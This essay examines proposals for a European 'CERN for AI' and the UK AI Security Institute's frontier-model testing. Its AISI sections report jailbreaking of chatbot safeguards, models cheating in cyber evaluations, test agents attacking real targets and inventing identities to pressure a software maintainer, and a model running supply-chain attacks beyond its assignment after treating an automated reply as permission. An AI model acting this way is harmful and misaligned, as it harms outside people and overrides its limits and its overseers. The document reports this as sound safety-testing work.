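A CERN for Frontier AI would compete with AI developers instead of relying on them for models, so its main problems would be money, chips and staff. A safety laboratory would be cheaper and less dangerous, but it may still be harder to run, because its founders can't get access to the models, its most important input, unless the owners agree to sell it.

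### The objections, and how they change in Europe

Ho and colleagues raised the strongest objections to their own project. They worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Researchers may do better work close to development, because they understand the systems more deeply, and the companies need safety experts of their own. Jones added that researchers at a distance would be less able to watch for risks as they arise, and that some might not want to work in a public body that lagged behind the field. Ho and colleagues proposed dual appointments or advisory roles for company researchers. They thought the problem might shrink if safety became a separate profession.

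A European laboratory would take few people away from frontier AI developers, since hardly any of those companies are based in the EU. It would more often recruit from universities or bring home researchers who had moved abroad, as ELLIS and CLAIRE had wanted since 2018. Its distance from these companies is a bigger problem. Dual appointments would require a company in California to lend staff to a foreign public laboratory, and European researchers would have fewer chances to learn informally how a new model behaves.

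Dependence on developers is harder to overcome. Anyone with deep access to a model might copy it, imitate it by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design to build another. Ho and colleagues suggested limiting membership, dividing information so that no one sees everything, and reviewing research internally before release. They also pointed out that some work needs less access than people assume. Researchers can develop evaluations by sending requests to a model, and those who study a model's internal workings may not need the newest one.

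That reply works better for research than for testing. A tester who has to judge whether a new model is safe to release cannot test last year's model instead. Charnock and colleagues also showed that testers who can only send requests to a model reach weaker conclusions than those with deeper access. Jones doubted that the companies' voluntary promises of access would mean much without regulation, and pointed to aerospace, where safety rules require companies to share information.

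This objection is stronger for Europe in one way and weaker in another. The AI Safety Project would have had the backing of the American and British governments from the start, and they had closer relations with the leading companies than any EU state did. The UK institute later had to negotiate its access with the developers. A European laboratory would start with less goodwill, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access under the AI Act, a power that no one had when Ho and colleagues wrote. That power would help a European laboratory only if the Commission used it on the laboratory's behalf, and a company that shares a model under legal pressure has little reason to offer more than the law requires.

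A shared laboratory could also spread dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Ho and colleagues recommended that their Collaborative tightly control the movement of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and suggested excluding states that were likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. This would be easier for a European body, because its members would already share a legal system and, in most cases, a military alliance, so they would have fewer reasons to suspect one another. But a laboratory that held unreleased American models would still attract spies, and one serious theft could end the developers' cooperation.

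Membership was disputed because Ho and colleagues wanted broad membership so that the whole world would accept the research, but a small group would be more secure. Jones thought that founding an international body was arguably harder now than after the Second World War, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. He found CERN's Council a good template in one respect, because each state has one vote, which makes it hard for a company or a single government to take over. The Council has also acted against a state, suspending Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

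European states could agree on members more easily, but agreement would still take time. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces CERN's negotiations back to December 1949, when the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory. Although the founders quickly chose Geneva after considering Danish, Dutch, Swiss and French sites, the convention entered into force almost five years after his proposal. A testing body on that timetable would miss several generations of models. An AI laboratory could at least build its equipment faster. According to Jones, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade building CERN's largest particle collider, while a computing centre can grow by adding processors and servers.

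A European body would have more trouble getting its findings recognized. Ho and colleagues expected broad membership to make countries use the project's findings, but a European body would have neither the United States nor China as a member, so it would have to persuade them with the quality of its work. It also couldn't easily buy wider support. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests paying members dividends from commercial models, but a body that only tests other people's models would have no such dividends to pay.

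Some critics think any laboratory is the wrong priority. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, recommends an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. It cites the example of the ozone layer, where governments first reached a general agreement, the Vienna Convention, then adopted the Montreal Protocol and tightened its controls step by step with the help of expert reviews. Political agreement made the technical work possible, so research without it might change little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also puts regulation and oversight first, so that governments can be sure no one is secretly doing unsafe training runs.

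This is a serious objection to a global safety laboratory, which would have no law behind it. The objection is much weaker in the EU, which passed its law before it had a laboratory. European regulators already have rules that call for test evidence, and they need people who can produce or check it.

Jones also thought that a CERN for AI might prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. He argued that technical tests reveal only some of what matters about an AI system, and that some risks appear only when people use it for a particular purpose. A European laboratory would have the same limitation, although a regulator that also follows how companies use a model would see some of the risks that laboratory tests miss.

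### From safety to sovereignty

So far, governments have built more of the part of Ho's scheme meant to establish consensus than of the laboratory. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, reports that a UN scientific panel of 40 researchers published its first assessment of AI in July 2026. She wants to link the panel's work with that of the international network of testing institutes, which lets national bodies compare methods but is not a shared laboratory.

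Meanwhile some of the idea's best-known supporters had turned to proposals for building models. In November 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) called for a partnership of "bridge powers", middle-sized countries outside the two AI superpowers. Its 29 authors included Bengio, who had worked on the 2023 and 2024 papers, and Holger Hoos of CLAIRE. Like the moonshot proposal of 2023, the blueprint cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. The partnership would help its members preserve their sovereignty and give them more influence over global AI governance.

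Abecassis and colleagues treat reliability mainly as a commercial opportunity. High-value industries must be able to control and trust AI tools before using them widely, and they argue that bridge powers could act as "trusted brokers" because of their data protection, rule of law and responsive governments. Those are real advantages for a supplier, but they don't enable anyone to examine a model. A hospital choosing between two systems would still need someone to test them.

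## 2023 to 2026: how the UK institute learned to test frontier models

While researchers circulated these proposals, the British government built the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests other organisations' models and trains no frontier models itself. It belongs to a single country, which has left the EU, so it is not the shared laboratory that CLAIRE or Ho and colleagues proposed. But its record is the best evidence of whether a European government can learn to test frontier models, and of how others use the institute's findings.

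### From task force to institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK institute as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit ended. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute kept the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, and its advisory board. Its job was to test new models before and after release for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

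AISI hired quickly. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, had hired 23 researchers since October and had started testing models before their release. In May it had more than 30 technical researchers and announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies it depended on. CLAIRE's network was far larger but had no single laboratory where a developer could have sent a model.

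By the spring of 2026 the institute employed roughly 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. One of them, Xander Davies, came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and at 25 he led the team that attacks models' safeguards. In 2018 the ELLIS signatories had worried that companies would outbid public employers for such people. Unlike a university, AISI could probably offer them the chance to work on models that nobody else outside their developers had seen.

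The institute is a government-funded research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025, presumably to cover several years. The Indian Express puts the government's total backing at £360 million. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what the UK institute gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report.

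These sums are large for a testing body but would be tiny for a CERN for AI. At the spending rate CLAIRE and euRobotics proposed for their 2023 moonshot, AISI's annual budget would last about two days. AISI also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which has other funders too. The project had raised £27 million by February 2026 and chose 60 research projects in its first round.

The institute's remit narrowed as it grew. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said its scientists would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that might undermine human control, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The change dropped the most politically contentious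 subjects and kept those where a government laboratory has the most to offer, because it can draw on the security services.

### Access by agreement

No law required companies to give AISI access to their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart as voluntary, and AISI also calls its work with Anthropic voluntary. Google DeepMind signed a new research memorandum with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed to collaborate on testing in May 2026. AISI also gained access by working with the US government. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and late that year their institutes together examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

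The companies got expert criticism in return. Davies's team sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gives an answer it should refuse. The team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and shared its results with the company, as it does with other developers. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told the New York Times.

Some evidence suggests that the safeguards have improved. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025. AISI's staff could still bypass the protections of every system they tested, but finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, now took them several hours instead of minutes. The companies were also working on their own defences, so AISI deserves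 only part of the credit.

The agreements let AISI test models in a form the public never gets. The institute can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, which detect and block requests for help with hacking.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and has had to replace its tests repeatedly. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved to the hidden-flag exercises described earlier, and then built "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. A flag exercise tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to complete dozens of linked steps across several machines.

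The Last Ones, a simulated company network, was the first range to attract wide attention. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on it. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

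Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text developers use to measure a model's work. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A tester that could use only a tenth as many would have underestimated the model.

The network was also an easier target than most real ones, since it had no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

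A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress on its own, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence because no model had completed that simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished one of the two simulations by then.

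Cheating by models is another reason to read such scores carefully. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules forbade. All five models in its study cheated, at rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

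### When the tests reached the internet

A week after AISI published that finding, some of the agents it was testing broke far more serious rules. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent, a model working on its own over many steps, had proposed malicious code to a real open-source software project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

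In 122 runs across seven models, the institute's agents were supposed to attack two simulated networks, with internet access on and the cyber classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs were not independent, though, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

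In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had not instructed any agent to deceive people. It could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent the agent believed it was still in an exercise.

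The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, so they did not have to break out of a closed test environment. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its account of the institute's technical report that the instructions did not spell out what the agents must not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. That mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound.

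The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions. With the filters off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. His criticism is fair for these runs, although AISI says it already restricted network access in its other evaluations. The institute also had less excuse than most, because that spring it had published a benchmark of whether agents can escape from sealed test environments, and had seen an agent inside one work out which organisation was running it. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

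AISI now gives an agent internet access only when there is a positive reason to do so. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, helped it clean up, and planned an outside review by METR, an independent testing organisation. Containment is therefore a basic need for a testing body, along with skilled staff and access to models. A shared European laboratory that made the same mistake would have to answer to several governments and to the model's developer.

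### What the institute found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI based a test on the accident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the institute put the model into a simulated internet to see whether it would do what the July agents had done. The cyber classifiers were off again, but this time no real systems were within reach. AISI was looking for unintended behaviour, whereas the 32-step attack had measured a skill that the institute had asked the model to show.

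GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside the limits of its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people will install. AISI then rewrote the instructions to allow attacks only on the listed local systems, but the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated targets elsewhere.

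Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. So part of the 29.2 per cent may be due to an ambiguous answer that a human supervisor would not have given. That explanation is less convincing for the runs under the stricter instructions.

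AISI thought the main weakness of its results was that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation, which could have made the figure too high or too low. The institute said only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and the July incident supports this cautious conclusion. It also noted that a test built from past incidents can find only the kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

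The institute returned to measuring skill in December, this time with the internet off. It used Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no weakness planted for the model to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

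The computing for such a test can be cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for the newer model and $429 for the older, so all 23 successful runs together cost roughly $7,000. Designing the network, Zero Energy, took specialists from three organisations. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* that the institute had meant to use it for several months, but the models got through it the first time they were tried.

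Here too the institute made a mistake, and its set-up gave the models more access to the internal network at the start than it had intended, although they still had no passwords. The network also had no human defenders and no cloud services, which most organisations now use. The NCSC said that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it also thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

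### What standing the tests brought

Early access is the clearest sign that developers came to value the institute. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. AISI had once estimated that its deepest round of tests would take several weeks, so it had evidently learned to work faster or was willing to publish a narrower result. OpenAI has also published its own account of the July runs, and it answered the December result by pointing out that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter safeguards.

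The British government relies on AISI more than anyone else does. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, who became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In a letter published on 30 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain" (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham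 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have copied the institute by setting up similar bodies, and the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules similar in some ways to the British approach. AISI has agreements with Canada, Australia's institute and Inria, France's national institute for digital research. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June 2026. The institute coordinated the first international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, and gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. It also takes part in the international network of testing institutes, which ran a joint exercise on testing agents in 2025 and met in Seoul in July 2026.

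But imitation and cooperation are weaker evidence of credibility than reliance. A government that founds its own institute may admire AISI's work, or may not want to depend on it. The joint tests with the Americans come closer to reliance, since each side put its name to the other's work. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Burnham wants to go further. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. It is too early to know whether other G20 members will use the standards.

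### What developers can still refuse

AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. When it published the 29.2 per cent figure on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. The institute could inform OpenAI, the public and ministers, but OpenAI would decide whether to change anything.

The institute also cannot insist on seeing a model. Labour came to power promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. In November 2026 Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

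The weakness of this arrangement became obvious on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand, although it did give it to comparable American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, calls this the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The company gave no public reason. British officials suspected a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies, and in June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. AISI's incident report, which found Mythos 5 mainly responsible, may have soured relations, but there is no evidence that it did.

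Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the matter in Parliament. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* records that Burnham replied in general terms about AI's risks and benefits, while a government spokesperson said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies might keep new models from the institute. AISI still examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn.

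By then the institute had nearly three years of experience, a good reputation and more money than any similar body. Its skill had persuaded companies to cooperate, but the institute still could not count on access to the next model, because the companies could change their minds or a decision in Washington could block it. An EU body could at least ask the Commission to use its powers under the AI Act.

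When a developer refuses access, AISI can still test models with public weights, which requires nobody's permission. In July 2026 it found that the best of them performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tester limited to public models could still warn a government about what criminals would soon be able to download, but only after customers of the companies with closed models had been using similar capabilities for months.

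## 2024 to 2025: von der Leyen's pledge and the first detailed designs

In April 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers reported that European researchers lacked the computing power to build their own AI tools. Three months later, Ursula von der Leyen promised a body modelled on CERN but gave no detailed plans for it. A Brussels think tank then wrote them.

### An institute for AI in science

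Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, asked for the report in July 2023. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, an independent panel that usually takes a year to answer such requests, produced it. Its chair, Nicole Grobert, a professor of nanomaterials at Oxford, told Science Business that "the pressure to finish was enormous". The panel worried that private technology companies dominated AI research.

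The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) recommends a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, or EDIRAS. It would give publicly funded researchers large amounts of computing power, cloud infrastructure, good data and training. The advisers also wanted partnerships that would open up companies' data and help pay for specialised tools, such as AI research assistants. According to Research Professional News, the advisers suggested a separate AI science council to distribute funding.

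Holger Hoos of CLAIRE was "thrilled" that the idea was gaining ground but thought the plan was too narrow because it left out engineering, manufacturing and public administration. Vestager defended the focus on science, joking that using AI to plan dinner might not be worth the energy. A Commission official argued that the EU should look for niches where it could lead instead of copying American chatbots.

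Hoos also thought the institute was too dispersed. He wanted a new central facility with supercomputers used only for AI, and he feared that the Commission could set up a distributed institute cheaply by renaming existing programmes. Grobert replied that a distributed institute would include every part of Europe, that home working had made a single site outdated, and that the plan involved heavy investment in new infrastructure. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, pointed out that most CERN scientists work elsewhere. Those scientists do, however, share machines at a single site.

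The report's lack of a budget weakened Grobert's reply. She called the cost a matter for the Commission. A Commission source thought the most plausible route was a pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, with expansion from 2028. Mattias Björnmalm, secretary general of CESAER, an association of technical universities, liked the plan but complained that politicians too often announced ambitions and then cut the programmes meant to deliver them.

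EDIRAS would have helped scientists use AI, not examine it for danger. The advisers came closest to addressing safety when they asked for systems that fit "European values" and, according to the Swiss academy SCNAT, for research on the ethical and legal problems of using AI in science. Neither would have required access to unreleased models.

### One sentence about CERN

On 18 July 2024, von der Leyen published *Europe's Choice*, her programme for a second term as Commission president. In it, she promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN" (von der Leyen, 2024). The European Parliament re-elected her that afternoon by 401 votes to 284. According to Science Business, her speech before the vote did not mention research.

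*A "watershed" moment*, a podcast from Friends of Europe, another Brussels think tank, introduced the plan as something its listeners had probably missed. The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024) called the details "scarce".

Even the name was ambiguous. In Brussels a research council is normally a funder, like the European Research Council, which awards grants to scientists and which von der Leyen promised to expand in the same document. The name therefore suggested something like the advisers' grant-giving council, but the comparison with CERN, which runs machines, suggested a laboratory. European Interest reported that Grobert welcomed the pledge as a sign that her panel's proposal was "gaining traction". The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that wrote the detailed plans, considered proposals like hers too narrow and used the same pledge to argue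 for something far larger.

Von der Leyen's pledge was part of her plans for industry. *Ursula von der Leyen sets priorities for new EU presidential term* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists it under AI innovation, next to supercomputing for start-ups and a strategy for spreading AI through industry and public services. She wanted Europe to lead in making and using AI, and she did not connect the new council with checking the safety of models built by others.

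### What €31.5 billion would buy

CFG, then called the International Center for Future Generations, published its first design on 4 September 2024. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, proposed an institution that would build "trustworthy" general-purpose models at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Their itemised estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
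|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 NVIDIA GB200 units at about €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | a markup on the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year each |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with the chips in use 80 per cent of the time |
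| Other operations | €1 billion | maintenance and administration |

Most of the estimate holds up. Its energy assumptions produce a bill of about €0.9 billion, not €1.5 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total. Hardware and buildings take up 78 per cent of the money. Staff would cost €1.5 billion a year, roughly twenty times the British institute's entire annual budget, which suggests how much more it costs to build frontier models than to test them.

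The laboratory's 200,000 GB200 units would have contained 400,000 AI processors, two in each. The eight supercomputers then run by EuroHPC, the EU body that buys shared machines, had about 32,000, mostly of an older generation. American companies were already planning on a larger scale. Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, and OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly begun planning a site with millions of chips for 2028 to 2030. Juijn and colleagues thought that 200,000 units would make Europe competitive by 2026, but that parity would probably have been brief.

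The European institution would run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, rather than try to beat the American companies with the method they already use. Its proponents argued that private developers mostly copy one another, so if the current way of building models can't produce trustworthy systems, they will all fail. One programme might combine learned models with formal logic, another might build systems with mathematical guarantees on how they behave, and a third might study the patterns inside existing models to understand and change what they do.

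CLAIRE had wanted people and computers together in one hub, and ELLIS had objected to any central site. Juijn and colleagues proposed putting researchers in a single "talent hub", in a well-connected city with an existing AI community, and the computers on one to five separate campuses with plenty of land and a steady supply of clean power. They set the limit at five because chips exchange data constantly during a large training run, and spreading them across every member state would slow the run too much. They estimated that a campus with 40,000 units could still train a model as large as those the leading companies were developing.

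The project would begin as a European one and could later admit like-minded countries, as Horizon Europe had done with Canada and New Zealand. By the following January, CFG wanted some non-EU countries to join from the start. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) named the UK, Switzerland and Canada as natural founding members. All three have major AI centres and could contribute money, and the UK and Canada already had AI safety institutes. Countries that joined later could become full members, with votes and access to sensitive work, or pay less for partial membership and see only the less sensitive research.

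### A CERN without the treaty

The January 2025 blueprint addressed the questions that the first report had left open, beginning with the laboratory's legal form. Petropoulos and colleagues commissioned The Good Lobby, an outside organisation, to compare CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, Europe's research infrastructure consortia and imec, a Belgian non-profit research centre.

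They chose the Joint Undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC uses, which Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to set up. This type of EU body runs research partnerships between public and private organisations. It can take money from the EU, governments and companies, sell products, set its own pay and accept members from outside the EU. They also chose it for speed, because EuroHPC began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty would probably take years.

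A Member Representative Board would control the institution. Each country would nominate one political representative, whom a supermajority would have to approve, and the Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. Votes would partly reflect each country's investment. The board would appoint the Executive Director and decide major strategic questions but stay out of daily management, an arrangement Petropoulos and colleagues took from the European Space Agency. They had seen political interference damage other public bodies and feared that governments with influence over individual programmes would favour their own industries.

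Two expert boards would advise the representatives. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the institution on strategic matters and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models. Programme directors would have a great deal of freedom, as they do at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each would spend three months defending a plan before experts, then get five to seven years to carry it out.

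CFG's blueprint takes little from CERN. Hoos and Irgens later listed a founding treaty, purely public money and a scientific delegate from each state among CERN's six attributes, and the blueprint lacks all three. It also replaces CERN's one vote per state with votes partly based on funding. It keeps the pooling of talent, money and equipment, plus a promise to share the benefits. CFG made each change mainly for speed and cost, but the result would have looked more like a state-controlled technology company with a research budget than like CERN.

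The funding would also be less secure than CERN's. The EU, member governments and companies would commit most of the initial money in advance, but income from licences, company-funded programmes and renting out spare computing power would vary from year to year. Petropoulos and colleagues pointed out that AI chips last about four years and that the initial sum could not sustain the institution indefinitely, so it would also need long-term commitments.

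The source of the first €30 billion was also uncertain. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues called it unrealistic to simply divert that much from the EU budget, and suggested joint borrowing, as in the pandemic, or a pool of EU, national and private money. Joint borrowing would require the institution to earn enough to repay its loans, which would put it under pressure to sell models early. This would conflict with the cautious release expected of a product sold on trust. Juijn and colleagues warned that some participating companies might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and wanted the leadership to guard against this, but they did not discuss whether the institution's own debts might have the same effect.

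### Open research and restricted work

CFG wanted most research to be open, but it expected the most valuable work to attract spies. Juijn and colleagues therefore divided the laboratory into two tiers, using RAND's security scale, which runs from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most determined state agencies. The lower tier, at SL1 or SL2, would cover most of the research, and private companies could take part. The upper tier, at SL3 or SL4, would hold models with dangerous capabilities, defensive technologies such as automated cybersecurity, and a unit for assessing AI risks. Governments would need strong security of their own before they could see its results.

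The upper tier may still have been too weak. Juijn and colleagues expected attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million, but initially required only SL3 to protect models. On the scale they used, SL3 is likely to stop attackers at the lower end of that range, such as criminal syndicates, but it takes SL4 to stop most ordinary operations by leading state agencies. They expected to raise the level later, but the laboratory would have been most exposed when it was new.

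The blueprint divided the work according to security needs. Universities and companies across Europe would carry out most of the open programmes, while permanent in-house teams would do nearly all the restricted work. Petropoulos and colleagues also expected this division to make the politics easier, since many countries could host open programmes even if only one had the central site.

The institution would restrict access to its finished models as they became more capable. At first it would publish them for anyone to use. If a model was too dangerous to publish, qualified firms could license its weights, and if licensing was also too risky, customers could use the model only through the institution's servers. The institution would need staff who could test for dangerous capabilities to judge when a model should move from one stage to the next.

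### Where safety comes in

In CFG's design, safety is mainly a quality of the product. Juijn and colleagues relied on the EU's ethics guidelines, which define a trustworthy system as one that is safe, robust and secure, takes in the views of many kinds of people and has an accountable provider. They considered building such a system an unsolved scientific problem. To prevent commercial work from crowding out research on this problem, Petropoulos and colleagues reserved at least 25 per cent of computing and staff spending for foundational research on how models work and how to make them reliable. On the 2024 estimate, a quarter of the staff budget is about €375 million a year, around five times the British institute's total spending.

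The laboratory would test its own frontier models before scaling them up or releasing them, following a "Safety and Security Framework" based on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a model passed a set level of skill in synthetic biology, for example, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely and protect it better against theft. The Scaling and Deployment Board would check that the staff followed the framework.

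The 2024 report had gone further. Its upper tier included a Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure unit (RAID), which Juijn and colleagues compared to the British institute. RAID would collect information about threats from outside organisations and from frontier models, assess the risks with the latest evaluation techniques, and report them to the relevant national authorities. It would also help developers and governments coordinate the disclosure of dangerous capabilities. It would pass a report of an AI-assisted cyberattack to the EU's cybersecurity agency, for instance, but would itself handle risks specific to AI, such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

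Earlier European plans for a CERN for AI had not included anything so close to a testing institute. Juijn and colleagues wanted a unit whose findings both governments and companies would trust. National authorities would get its risk assessments, and specialised agencies would get the reports in their own fields. Outside researchers and the public would see much less, because the unit would work behind the upper tier's security.

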